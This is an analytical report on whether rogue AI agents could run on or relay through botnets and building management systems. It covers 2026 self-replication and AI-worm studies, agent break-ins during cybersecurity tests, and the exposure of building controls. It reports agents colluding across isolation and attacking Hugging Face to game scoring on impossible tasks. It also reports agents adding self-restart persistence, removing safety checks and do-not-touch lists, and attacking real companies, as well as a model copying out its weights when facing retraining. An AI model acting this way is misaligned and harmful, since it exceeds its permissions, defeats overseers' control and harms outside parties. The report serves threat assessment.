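One well-equipped machine can also do the work of a pool of devices. *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026) describes running a model with about 750 billion weights on a MacBook Air with 24 gigabytes of memory. Most of the weights stayed on the laptop's internal drive, and the software loaded only the small fraction needed for each token. The laptop generated 0.21 to 0.72 tokens a second, which is not far below the speed of the 14 Petals servers, and its model was four times as large as theirs. However, the compressed model took up about 363 gigabytes, and a JACE 9000 controller has only 8 gigabytes of storage.

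### Why a botnet's total computing power misleads

Adding up the processing power of all the devices in a botnet is misleading because it assumes that they could work on one problem as if they were one computer. Large botnets contain hundreds of thousands of devices or more, so the total can look like the processing power of a data centre.

Memory is the most basic obstacle. A 70-billion-weight model takes up at least 35 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, or about 0.44 gigabytes for each of its 80 layers. A camera or speaker with half a gigabyte of memory could hardly hold a single layer alongside its normal software. Splitting the model into smaller shares puts more devices in the chain, and each one adds delay. Borzunov and colleagues described the same problem in 2022 for much better hardware. They noted that BLOOM at 16 bits per weight would need 44 GPUs with 8 gigabytes each, and therefore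 44 network trips per token. Storing the weights at 8 bits halved both numbers.

Home internet connections are another obstacle. Chen and colleagues report that people who contribute machines from home typically have speeds of 20 to 500 megabits a second. They ran the same model on three GPUs in a data centre and then on three GPUs spread across Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. Communication took up 18% of the time in the data centre and 57% across the three states.

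A slow connection is enough for one token at a time, but an agent's input can be long. An average Wactorz device request contains about 28,000 tokens. At 16 kilobytes per token, the amount that the Intel laptops exchanged, that is about 450 megabytes, which would take three minutes to send over a single 20-megabit-per-second link. The machines could keep their intermediate results to avoid repeating the transfer for every new token, but each long new document or log file would cause another wait.

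Household devices also drop off the network without warning when someone unplugs them, restarts the router or walks away with a phone. If 27 devices are each available 99% of the time and fail independently, all 27 are available at once only 76% of the time. When a device drops out, the others lose access to its share of the weights and to the intermediate results it held for the text so far.

Borzunov and colleagues measured the effect of such failures in 2023 by deliberately interrupting a model with 7.1 billion weights, split into four stages. With no failures, the standard method generated 15.5 tokens a second over a 1,024-token text. When one message in a thousand failed and the system had to start again each time, the speed fell to 0.48 tokens a second. At one failure in a hundred, it didn't finish within an hour. Petals still generated 2.2 tokens a second at that failure rate, because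 the user's computer keeps a copy of everything it has sent and can bring a replacement server up to date. But this requires spare servers that hold the same layers, so the pool needs several times as much memory.

Even if no device fails completely, the slowest one limits the speed of the whole group. *HALO* (2026) describes how one slow machine leaves the others idle when they split the work within layers. It also describes how a receiver that waits indefinitely for lost data can stall the whole calculation. A time limit on the wait prevents the stall but doesn't recover the data.

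### Work that does divide well

Devices are much more useful together when they don't need one another's results. A thousand small computers can each run a copy of a small model and sort a thousand messages at once. Nguyen and Nguyen found that even a Raspberry Pi 4 generated more than 15 tokens a second with a 135-million-weight model. The thousand copies wouldn't add up to one capable model, but losing one device would interrupt only its share of the work. The traditional uses of botnets, such as flooding a website with traffic or trying lists of stolen passwords, divide the same way, which is why criminals find weak devices worth hijacking.

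A split model also processes more tokens a second in total when it handles many requests at once, because one machine can work on the second request while the next machine works on the first. With three laptops, three users and a draft model, Berenbaum and Venkatachalam got 64.7 tokens a second in total from an 8-billion-weight model, compared with 24.5 for one user on one laptop without a draft model. The 14 Petals servers that generated 0.83 tokens a second for one user processed 179 tokens of input a second when they received 64 texts together.

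An agent could use a pool of devices to run many slow copies of itself on unrelated tasks, or to read a large collection of documents overnight. But within one task, it usually needs the result of one command before it can write the next, so extra devices don't make it finish sooner. Servers also gain from handling many requests at once, which is called batching. On eight data-centre GPUs, BLOOM went from about 4 tokens a second for one request to about 100 across 32 requests. Batching therefore does little to close the gap between a pool of devices and a server.

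### What a rented server offers instead

An H100, a common data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, can hold a 70-billion-weight model at 4 bits per weight. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) puts its speed at about 90 tokens a second, compared with 10 or 11 for a high-end Apple computer. Both figures are close to the limits that memory bandwidth sets, so real speeds would be somewhat lower.

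According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100 in mid-October, and the median advertised price was $3.53. Both prices are above Air and colleagues' figure of one to two dollars. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put newer GPUs considerably higher in late November, at $9.52 an hour for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300.

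One small model used an average of 19,000 tokens per task in Artificial Analysis's tests. A rented H100, at $2.74 an hour and 90 tokens a second, would generate that many in three and a half minutes for about 16 cents. The four Intel laptops would take nearly an hour with a draft model, and the home devices in the prima.cpp test would take more than two hours. Matching the H100's total output would take almost 70 of the Intel laptops, in groups of four, so each laptop's work is worth about 4 cents an hour. A hijacker wouldn't pay for the laptops or their electricity, but would have to break into them, keep them working together and avoid discovery to save the $2.74 an hour in rent.

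### Could rogue agents be shut out of the server market?

Like METR's threat model, the price comparison assumes that a rogue agent could rent a server. AI safety researchers disagree about how far governments and companies could prevent this.

Those who think a rogue agent could be denied hardware point out that rental companies and chip sellers can check who their customers are, even though it may be hard to stop the agent from making money through crime. An agent that runs more copies of itself needs more machines and accounts, so it becomes easier to find as it grows. The most capable systems also need more hardware. If a leading company's model took up 5 terabytes, for example, it would fill nearly eight servers with eight H100s each, and a new customer who rents that much hardware is more conspicuous than one who rents a single GPU.

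The opposing argument is that too many GPUs are already in circulation to control. They are in gaming PCs and data centres around the world, no authority tracks most of them, and some rental companies have asked for little or no proof of identity. An agent could also pay people to act for it, and strict rules in one country would achieve less if another country had lax ones. Police have rarely eliminated criminal hacking networks completely, even with considerable effort. Rental companies' checks on customers also wouldn't stop an agent from breaking into a company's GPU server, which only the owner's security could prevent.

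The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. People who doubt that every rogue agent could be found often accept that governments and companies could keep rogue agents off most of the world's GPUs, and that this would get easier as controls on new chips tightened. Limiting an agent to a few servers would greatly reduce the harm it could do, but it could still run. Small open-weight models have improved quickly, and one gaming GPU is enough to run a fairly capable agent, which makes it harder to keep them off all hardware.

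Hubs and controllers would therefore become attractive for hosting only if restrictions were very thorough. An agent that lost access to data centres would do better with gaming PCs, good laptops and office servers, including the PC that runs a building's BMS, than with a chain of thermostats. However, an agent with only one server left would have more reason to hide it by relaying traffic through other people's devices.

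## What have tests and incidents shown about AI agents that spread?

To spread to a new machine, an agent has to get in and leave something running there. A hosting agent must leave a working model, but a relaying agent needs only a small program. Until 2026, researchers mostly tested these skills separately. RepliBench, a set of tests from 2025, covered obtaining resources and model weights, installing the model on new machines and keeping it there, but did not test the whole sequence. According to Air and colleagues' summary, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 types of task. In another 2025 experiment, the open-weight Qwen2.5-32B copied itself in 70% of trials, but the researchers had given it direct access to the new machine.

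Two studies in 2026 tested AI agents on both breaking into systems and copying themselves. One tested hosting and the other mostly tested relaying, although readers could easily conclude from the second study's headline results that it tested both.

### Copying a whole model onto a new server

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, instructed agents to break into a named server and set up a language model there. They counted a trial as a success only if the new copy answered requests, and they left out trials in which the agent refused the task.

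| Agent's model | Trials without a refusal | Gained full access | Left a working model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 30 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 25 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 16 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 29 (81%) |

The Qwen models copied their own weights, but the Claude models had no access to theirs, so they installed the 122-billion-weight Qwen model. Claude Opus 4.6's 81% success rate therefore measures how well it could set up another model on a hacked server, not whether it could copy itself. Qwen3.6-27B refused in 11 trials, and counting them lowers its success rate to 27%.

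Gaining access to a server was often easier than getting a model to work on it. Claude Opus 4 gained full access in every trial but left a working model in only two. Qwen3.6-27B gained access in 28 trials. The model's files ended up on the new server in 27 of these, but the model worked in only 16. Nine months after Opus 4, Claude Opus 4.6 had largely overcome this difficulty, at least on servers with the right hardware. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

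The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a server in Canada, and it spread to servers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human intervention after the first instruction. This was a single demonstration, so it doesn't establish a success rate. If each step worked one time in three, independently of the others, about 4% of attempts would complete three steps.

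A copy can try more than one target, however. The number of copies grows if

servers tried per copy × success rate > 1

At a success rate of 33%, each copy would have to try more than three suitable servers on average. In the experiment, the researchers supplied the next server each time. An agent on the open internet would have to find reachable servers with a usable flaw and a large enough GPU. Air and colleagues think this search would probably be the main bottleneck, because few servers have suitable GPUs.

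The targets were also easy. Each had one simple flaw and no defensive software, and each stored its login details inside a web application, which real sites rarely do. But the researchers did not tune the models or their instructions for the task, so a determined attacker might get better results on the same targets.

An advanced commercial model acting on its own would face further barriers. It would have to take its weights with it or recreate them, and it might need specialised equipment and many more GPUs than the Qwen models did. Air and colleagues expect these barriers to weaken, since a capable system might train a smaller model to imitate it, use cheaper software for inference, or switch to an open-weight model. If it switched to an open-weight model, the copies would be of a different and probably weaker AI.

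None of this transfers easily to building or home equipment, which lacks the memory and would be slow to receive the model files. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes between well-connected servers. Sending the largest model's 119 gigabytes over a 20-megabit-per-second home connection would take about 13 hours.

### A worm made mostly of relays

A worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to another. For *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, published in June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow built a worm that uses a language model to decide how to attack each target. They released it in an isolated imitation of a company's network, made up of 33 virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. Most represented servers and office computers, and four represented small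 devices.

The worm ran without human help in 15 trials of seven days each. On average, it correctly identified the flaws in 31.3 machines, gained administrator access to 23.1 and started a copy of itself on 20.4, or 61.8% of the network. It took about five days to reach half the machines. Older worms can spread much faster because they repeat a fixed attack, whereas this one needed hundreds of responses from its model for each target.

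On a machine with a suitable GPU, the worm sets up its own copy of the model. Any other machine becomes a relay, which runs only the agent's program and sends its requests to a model elsewhere. Only five of the 33 machines counted as having GPUs. The worm spread to about 20 machines in an average run, so at least 15 or so of them would have been relays.

In the main experiments, none of the infected machines ran the model. The researchers didn't have enough GPUs to equip every simulated network, so all 15 runs shared a pool of 30 GPUs outside the networks. Each new copy sent its requests back through the chain of copies that had led to it, and the first machine passed them to the pool. Switching off the pool would have stopped every copy. The researchers argue that the worm has no single point of failure. That could be true once several infected machines run their own models, but the main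 experiments didn't test it.

The researchers tested hosting separately, on machines that the agent didn't have to break into, and it succeeded in 68.8% of the 32 trials described earlier. They think a more polished program would do better. But they never tested the full sequence, in which the worm breaks into a GPU machine, sets up the model there and uses it to spread further. Air and colleagues did show that sequence, but only on servers with GPUs.

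At first, the number of infected machines grew at a steady rate rather than accelerating with each new copy of the worm. This may be partly because the computing pool could handle only about ten requests at a time for each run, no matter how many copies there were. A new relay gave the worm another place to attack from but didn't let it process more requests at once.

### How the simulated small devices fared

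The results for the four small devices are the closest either study comes to building and home equipment:

| Simulated device | Attempts | Times the worm gained administrator access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart-home gateway | 18 | 13 | 72% |
| Industrial sensor | 18 | 13 | 72% |
| Printer | 22 | 14 | 64% |
| Network camera | 33 | 10 | 30% |

The success rates here follow from the counts. For three of the four devices, the paper prints percentages 4 to 9 points higher.

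Overall, the worm broke into the small devices in 50 of 91 attempts (55%), compared with 287 of 905 (32%) for the other machines. The difference reflects the flaws that the researchers chose to plant, which for the small devices included a default password and a missing permission check, so it doesn't prove that real cameras and gateways are easier to break into than real servers. But the result suggests that an unfamiliar type of device did little to hinder the worm when the flaw was simple.

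Repeated attempts made the worm much more likely to get into a device. A device that resists 70% of attempts has about a 66% chance of being breached at least once in three independent attempts (1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66). No machine in the study had more than 15 successes, so each success probably represents one of the 15 runs. If so, the worm breached the camera in ten runs, even though most attempts on it failed. Different copies of the worm kept returning to machines that others had failed to enter, and nobody was watching for the failures.

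These figures are for administrator access, which comes before relaying. Across all types of machine, the worm started a copy of itself in 88% of the cases where it gained access, but the table of targets doesn't break this down by device. All four "devices" were ordinary virtual machines running a compact version of Linux, and the worm could install missing software on them from a local store. A real camera may have a different processor, very little storage, or software that its maker has locked. The study is therefore better evidence that an agent could break into such devices than that it could run its program on them.

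That gap matters less than it might seem, because botnets already run small programs on real cameras and routers. The study adds an agent that can choose a different way into each device. It doesn't show how much of the agent's program would fit on the device. A relay that only forwards traffic needs much less than the full copies in this experiment, which could each plan and carry out attacks with help from a remote model.

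### What the test network left out

The 61.8% average doesn't predict results on a real network, because the test conditions favored the worm. The researchers had planted at least one flaw in every machine. No machine had antivirus software or an active firewall, and nobody responded to the intrusion. Every machine could also connect to every other, which the researchers describe as a worst case. If only a fifth of the machines in an office had a usable flaw, a worm relying on such flaws could infect at most a fifth of them.

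This worm would also have had fewer places to run its model on a building network. Most building networks have no GPU servers, so every copy would have to send its requests to a model outside the building. The worm could still spread, but the owner could stop all the copies by cutting off that traffic.

Other limitations probably made the worm look weaker than a determined attacker's would be. The researchers used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 and left out features that would have made the worm harder to detect. Most failed break-ins came from mistakes in the code the model wrote, and newer models make fewer of these. Three machines had flaws that became public in 2026, after the model's training had ended, but the worm could consult the published descriptions and gained administrator access to those machines in 41 of 67 attempts. This is a concern for equipment that goes months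 or years without updates.

One accident may be more relevant to buildings than the averages. The researchers mistakenly packaged a file of the network's administrator passwords with the worm in one run, which they excluded from their results. The agent found the passwords and shared them with its other copies, which then spread much faster. After 80 hours the researchers shut down the copies by hand but missed one, which used the same passwords to spread through the network again.

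A building's maintenance contractor or integrating platform may hold a similar collection of logins, and anyone who obtains those logins doesn't need to find a flaw in each controller. The accident also shows that it is hard to clean up a network one machine at a time.

### Do agents try to spread without being told to?

In both studies, the researchers told the agents to spread, so the results measure ability and provide little evidence about inclination. Air and colleagues summarise some earlier evidence on inclination. In one experiment, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control group. In another, more than half of the models tried to replicate when researchers gave them control of a group of servers and put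 them under operational pressure.

Those experiments created situations likely to bring out the behaviour. By the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests. But the success rate it measured when models did try had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. Air and colleagues conclude that current systems may not have a lasting motive to replicate. They warn that training models to pursue long tasks could produce one, because an agent is more likely to finish a long task if nobody shuts it down.

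There were some hints of this in the Toronto experiments. In two runs, the agent arranged for its copy to restart automatically if someone stopped it, which the researchers hadn't asked for or rewarded. At other times it edited a list of machines that it was supposed to leave alone, or removed a safety check that kept a copy from starting. The researchers' outer barriers, which the agent couldn't reach, held every time. But the researchers had told the agent to spread, and all of its actions described here helped it do so. They show that an agent may go beyond its instructions to pursue a goal, but not that it would adopt spreading as a goal by itself.

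### The break-ins of 2026

Agents entered real organisations' systems during several cybersecurity tests in 2026. The testers had not intended this, so the incidents are better evidence of what agents are inclined to do than experiments in which researchers ask an agent to spread.

The largest incident involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, with some safeguards switched off. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reported that the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets on Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator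 access to a group of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure and attacked one other outside service.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scoring worked. In their reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside the scope of their task, but they took part because it would help the group.

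Large numbers of agents cooperated without copying their models anywhere, because OpenAI was already running them. A large share of their runs ended at about the same time early on 12 July, and activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. METR attributes the drop partly to the runs ending and partly to the attack's failure to produce anything useful about the scoring. Independent copies of the models would not have depended on OpenAI's test runs.

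The agents used other people's machines as relays. METR describes shared tools that let them reach the internet through a hacked cloud workspace belonging to a customer of the computing company Modal. OpenAI found that, in a separate episode in May, an agent used someone else's login to set up a small program on Hugging Face's hosting service to relay web traffic. Both relays ran on cloud computers with reliable connections, not on household devices.

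Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which models attacked real systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of code, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from that system to get into more of the company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application, but stopped after recognising that the system was real.

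According to Anthropic, Claude did not copy out its own weights or deliberately try to escape in any of these cases. Only the package spread to the 15 systems and ran there, while the model kept running on the infrastructure used for the test.

In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems. It also revised its explanation of the earlier break-ins, which it had first blamed mainly on a faulty test set-up. It now concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of Mythos 5's run with clearer signs that the systems were real, its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unmistakable. The research model's decision to stop may also have been luck, since it usually continued in reruns. Anthropic still found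 no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no coordination between agents.

AISI's incident began on 25 July, when agents working on a cybersecurity challenge were deliberately given internet access. AISI found that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Scientific American reported that 17 came from Claude Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions included sending people malicious files and planting hidden instructions for AI coding tools. The agents also left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse, which would let one agent continue another's work without copying a model. The attempts failed and caused no known harm, according to the technical paper quoted by Willison (2026).

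The incidents are limited evidence of what agents do in ordinary use, because the testers had asked the models to carry out cyberattacks and had switched off safeguards that normally block such attacks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that this was true of AISI's testing as well as Anthropic's. Still, the agents chose targets that nobody had given them, and some continued after recognising that those targets were real.

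### Were any buildings or homes involved?

The main targets in these incidents were cloud servers, research infrastructure, company databases, software projects and the people who maintain them. None was a building controller, home hub or consumer robot. This fits the agents' goals, since they were trying to get answers, login details or a better score, and a thermostat can't provide any of these.

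It's harder to rule out minor contact with such devices. METR's investigation didn't cover targets other than Hugging Face, and Anthropic's July account doesn't identify most of the 9,000 targets its research model scanned. A scan that wide could have included an exposed camera or controller. If the model could have completed its task through one, it might have done so, just as it used the unrelated company's web application.

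This makes some routes into a building more plausible than others. An agent might enter a BMS because its task concerned the building, because the BMS was connected to a company it was attacking, or because the BMS was the first machine it could reach that had a weak password. No agent in the incidents gathered devices to use later as computing power. But METR found agents that built shared tools and took risks to benefit the group, so some planning beyond an agent's own task is possible.

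### Which use does the evidence support?

The evidence that small devices could serve as relays for a rogue AI is much stronger than the evidence that they could host one. In both 2026 studies, every model that agents set up ran on GPUs with at least 80 gigabytes of memory each. Among the devices compared earlier, only a humanoid robot with the top Jetson module has that much. Neither study tested a smaller model on the kind of office PC that runs a building management system, and no experiment has shown an agent breaking into such a PC, setting up a smaller model there and using that model to spread.

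There is direct evidence for relaying from the Toronto experiments, in which dozens of copies used a model running on other machines, and from the OpenAI agents' use of hacked cloud services. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about whether a real controller or speaker would accept the agent's program.

There is less evidence that such agents can control equipment. Administrator access to the simulated sensor or gateway might have let the worm read measurements or send commands, but the researchers measured only access and copying. They didn't connect the machines to physical equipment or ask the agent to operate it.

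## How secure are building management systems?

The Toronto researchers planted simple flaws, such as a default password, in the simulated devices that their worm attacked. Many real building systems have equally simple flaws. Engineers designed much of this equipment for private networks that only facilities staff could reach, and owners later connected it to the internet.

### Commands without a check on the sender

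The original version of BACnet doesn't check who sends a command, so anyone who can send messages to a controller may be able to change a temperature or stop a fan without needing a password or a software flaw.

KNX, a standard that many European buildings use for lighting, blinds and heating, has a similar weakness. According to *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026), a survey for the security company Bitsight, the version of KNX for computer networks acts as a bridge to the building's own wiring. If the bridge is open to the internet, an outsider can take full control of the automation.

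The Niagara Framework has a login, so its security problems come mostly from how people set it up. Umbelino often finds older Niagara systems online with weak passwords. Newer versions are more secure, but installers often leave the administration pages poorly configured. According to TrendAI, the FBI has warned that Niagara's communication protocol reveals information about a system before anyone logs in.

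Secure versions of BACnet and KNX exist, but few buildings use them. The secure version of BACnet usually requires new hardware, and installers often ignore KNX's.

### Old equipment and divided responsibility

Industrial control equipment can stay in service for 20 to 30 years, and Umbelino notes that engineers are reluctant to touch anything that still works. Updates are therefore slow, even for serious flaws. TrendAI found 237 exposed controllers made by Delta Controls, and all appeared to run software with a critical flaw that the company had fixed more than six years earlier. Another 548 exposed devices belonged to product lines that no longer receive security fixes. Umbelino also reports that 26% of public warnings about flaws in industrial equipment came with neither a patch nor any other remedy.

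Default passwords are another common problem, and a contractor who sets up twenty sites the same way may leave the same password and open connection at all of them. Umbelino points out that an intruder who gets into one site can get into the other nineteen.

Responsibility for security is often unclear. Facilities teams usually run the BMS, while a separate IT department protects the office computers. TrendAI describes facilities teams connecting controllers to a business internet line without telling IT, which leaves the controllers outside the company's firewall. In a shared building, the landlord usually runs the heating and cooling, so even a tenant with excellent security may depend on equipment it can't inspect.

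People also forget what they have connected. Dark Reading's *Lights Out* (2021) describes a European building where a contractor installed a temporary internet gateway during construction. The contractor should have removed it at handover, but nobody did, and the building's managers believe attackers later used it to get in.

### How common are flaws that attackers already use?

A known exploited vulnerability is a published flaw that attackers have already used. The number of these is a better guide to danger than the total number of flaws, because attackers never use most flaws.

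Claroty, a company that sells security for physical equipment, analysed more than 467,000 building management devices in 529 organisations for a 2025 report. In 75% of the organisations, at least one device had a security flaw that attackers are known to have exploited. In 69%, at least one had a flaw that criminals had used for ransomware, disabling computers and demanding payment. In 51%, devices with these ransomware-linked flaws were also insecurely connected to the internet.

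These are percentages of organisations, not devices, so the 75% figure doesn't mean that three quarters of building equipment is easy to break into. The organisations had an average of about 880 devices each. If every organisation had that many and the flaws were spread at random, one flawed device in 640 would produce that figure. The true proportion is probably higher, because buildings often have dozens of copies of the same controller, so flaws cluster.

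The 51% figure is the most relevant to a rogue AI, which would usually start from outside the organisation. An agent that had already broken into an office computer might also be able to reach the other vulnerable devices.

### The Niagara flaws

A flaw in Niagara can matter more than a flaw in a single controller because Niagara can command a whole building. Nozomi Networks' *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in Tridium Niagara Framework* reports 13 flaws, including weak protection of stored passwords, wrong permissions on important files and poor checking of input. Tridium has released patches.

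None of the flaws scores above 7.7 on the usual ten-point severity scale, but combining them could let an intruder take over the whole device. The intruder could then change how the building runs, shut systems down or attack other computers on the network.

The attack that Nozomi describes works only if the intruder already has access to the building's network and someone has configured a particular network service without encryption. Niagara shows a warning on its security dashboard when encryption is off for this service. A well-run building would therefore be safe from this attack even before it installed the patches.

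TrendAI describes about 1,370 exposed Niagara devices as vulnerable to the attack without accounting for these conditions. It judged the devices by their reported software versions, which don't show whether anyone had turned off encryption or whether an intruder could reach the local network. The devices probably need the patch, but an attacker couldn't necessarily take over all of them.

A complete takeover would let a rogue AI control the equipment and use the controller as a relay. The controller in Nozomi's example, a JACE 8000, has too little memory to be a practical host.

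### How many devices are on the open internet?

Internet-scanning companies regularly count the industrial control systems they find online, which include building controls as well as factory, power and water equipment. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) reports an average of about 134,000 exposed hosts (machines that respond at a public internet address) in early 2026, about 4% more than in 2024. Umbelino counted around 180,000 addresses a month during 2025.

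Part of the difference comes from what each company counts. Many devices connect through services that change their addresses often. If a controller received a new address every week, a monthly count of addresses would include it about four times. Umbelino chose a monthly count over a yearly one to limit these repeats, but some remain. Censys's average should be less inflated if it comes from shorter scans.

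The companies also look for different kinds of equipment. Umbelino searched for 15 communication protocols, including one used by a program that runs on ordinary computers and monitors backup power supplies. Searches for the 13 protocols in the previous year's survey found about 170,000 addresses a month for most of 2025, so the two added protocols account for roughly 10,000 addresses.

Decoys are another source of error. Security researchers put fake control systems online to study attackers, and Umbelino warns that some of these decoys get past the filters.

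A broad enough definition can make the total more than a hundred times larger. Palo Alto Networks' *The Cartography of Risk* (2026), based on work with Siemens and the Idaho National Laboratory, puts the number of exposed "OT-related" devices at nearly 20 million in 2024. It reports this as a 332% increase from 6 million in 2023, but the increase between those figures is about 233%.

| Source | What it counted | Period | Total |
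|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | Hosts running industrial control services | early 2026 | about 134,000 |
| Censys | Industrial control services, of which one host can run several | 2024 | over 145,000 |
| Umbelino | Addresses using any of 15 protocols, per month | 2025 | about 180,000 |
| Palo Alto Networks | "OT-related" devices | 2024 | nearly 20 million |

Nobody has a good worldwide figure for the share of exposed industrial devices that are building equipment. In 2024, Censys' *Internet-Connected Industrial Control Systems (Part One)* found over 40,000 exposed devices in the United States and linked more than half of them to building controls. In the UK, it found about 1,700 administration pages for industrial equipment, over 80% of them for buildings. The US total was still above 40,000 in early 2026, so if the share hasn't changed, more than 20,000 of those devices are building controls.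 The worldwide number of exposed building devices is probably in the tens of thousands.

Exposed hosts are a small part of all building equipment. The 529 organisations in Claroty's data alone had more than three times as many devices as Censys found exposed worldwide across all kinds of industrial equipment. However, an exposed supervisory controller may give access to hundreds of field controllers, so an outsider could command more devices than the number of exposed hosts suggests.

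An intruder may not need to know building protocols. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that more than 80% of the exposed hosts Censys found also run an ordinary service such as a web page or a remote login. AI agents have had far more practice with these services than with building protocols, because the services are common targets in hacking tests.

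### Why nobody tells the owners

About 70% of the hosts in Censys's count are on consumer and mobile networks. Pogorelec reports that Verizon's mobile network carries 10% of them and 27.5% of the exposed screens that operators use to run equipment.

When researchers find an exposed device, they normally look up who holds its internet address and send a warning. For a controller on a mobile connection, the records usually list only the phone company, which doesn't run the equipment and can't change its settings. Censys calls this the "exposure notification gap". The owner may not know the connection exists. In July 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that contractors sometimes install mobile modems without documenting them, so an organisation's security scans can miss them.

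Umbelino argues that internet providers should help, since they know which customer uses each IP address. Without their help, a dangerous device can stay online for years after researchers notice it.

The same lack of information hinders an attacker who wants to target a particular building, because a scan finds thousands of controllers without their street addresses. But TrendAI found devices that exposed room names and, in some cases, contact details for maintenance staff, which could be enough to identify the site.

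### Are data centres exposed?

TrendAI reported 6,300 exposed devices within one kilometre of 1,063 American data centres, but its own account of its methods gives good reasons to doubt that the devices are linked to the data centres. Such a link would be important for AI safety, because data centres run the most capable models and can't operate for long without cooling.

The study located devices using databases that estimate where an internet address is. These databases often record the place where an internet provider registered a whole block of addresses, such as its regional office or a point in the city centre. In New York, 423 addresses had the same coordinates. The databases placed 92% of the study's devices in 15 clusters near official city-centre points. A controller in a warehouse on the edge of a city could therefore appear to be next to a downtown data centre.

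TrendAI acknowledges that it can't match devices to particular buildings, but argues that this limitation strengthens its main finding because the devices are real and in the same cities as the data centres. This evidence supports a claim about exposed equipment in American cities, but not one about data centres.

Other numbers in the study are also less dramatic than the headline. The 6,300 devices correspond to 3,991 internet addresses, so the number of separate machines is uncertain. In TrendAI's breakdown by age, only 100 of the 1,063 data centres appeared to have an exposed device nearby. That share was 13.1% for data centres with permits from 2021 onwards and 4.9% for those with permits from before 2010. TrendAI suggests that companies may have built the newer ones too hastily, but the difference could instead reflect how close each group is to the points where the databases place internet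 addresses.

The best evidence of a link to data centres is 16 devices from Vertiv and its Liebert brand, which specialise in cooling and backup power for them. Even these devices could be in the server room of an ordinary office.

The study is more useful as a sample of what is exposed in large American cities. BACnet and Niagara accounted for 81% of the devices, far more than factory or power equipment did. At 143 addresses, TrendAI found systems using more than one protocol, mostly Niagara with BACnet. These systems are probably integrating platforms, which makes them more valuable to an intruder than a single air handler.

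### Evidence from outside the security industry

Claroty, Nozomi, Bitsight, TrendAI and Palo Alto Networks all sell security products or services, and Censys sells data about exposed systems. Alarming figures help their business, which doesn't make the figures wrong but may affect which ones they put in headlines, as with TrendAI's data centres.

Independent researchers and government agencies confirm the basic weaknesses. DIVD, a group of Dutch volunteers who look for vulnerable systems and warn the people responsible, documented one case in *Exposed BACnet devices* (2022). They came across open BACnet devices in December 2021 while dealing with an unrelated security emergency, found more when they searched, and sent two rounds of warnings in 2022. They advised owners to give contractors a protected connection and to stop controllers from reaching the company's other computers.

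CISA's *KNX Protocol* (2023) confirms that attackers can lock owners out of some KNX devices, possibly permanently, and that the agency had received reports of such attacks. CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 15 July 2026, according to inside.lighting's *U.S. Issues Cybersecurity Warning for Building Automation Protocol* (2026). No software patch exists because the weakness is in the KNX standard. Scans by Alpha Strike Labs still find more than 16,000 potentially vulnerable KNX systems online, mostly in Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

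The public agencies provide much better evidence that attacks happen than of how many buildings are at risk. The companies' scans are almost the only source for totals.

### The locked office building

Attacks on building systems were rare for a long time. Two of the better-known early cases date from 2016, when ransomware affected room locks at an Austrian hotel and a flood of internet traffic disrupted the heating in two Finnish apartment buildings.

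In October 2021 a German engineering firm lost contact with hundreds of devices in an office building whose automation system it had built. Dark Reading reports that attackers got in through a connection left open to the internet. They erased three quarters of the building's KNX devices, including light switches, motion detectors and shutter controls, and locked them with a password. The password feature was meant to protect the devices from tampering, but the firm hadn't set a password.

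For several weeks, people had to switch the lights on and off at the central circuit breakers. The device makers couldn't remove the password. Limes Security, an Austrian company that the firm asked for help, eventually recovered it from one of the devices. The attackers had used the same password throughout the building, so the firm had the system running again within 30 minutes. A different password for each device would have made recovery much harder.

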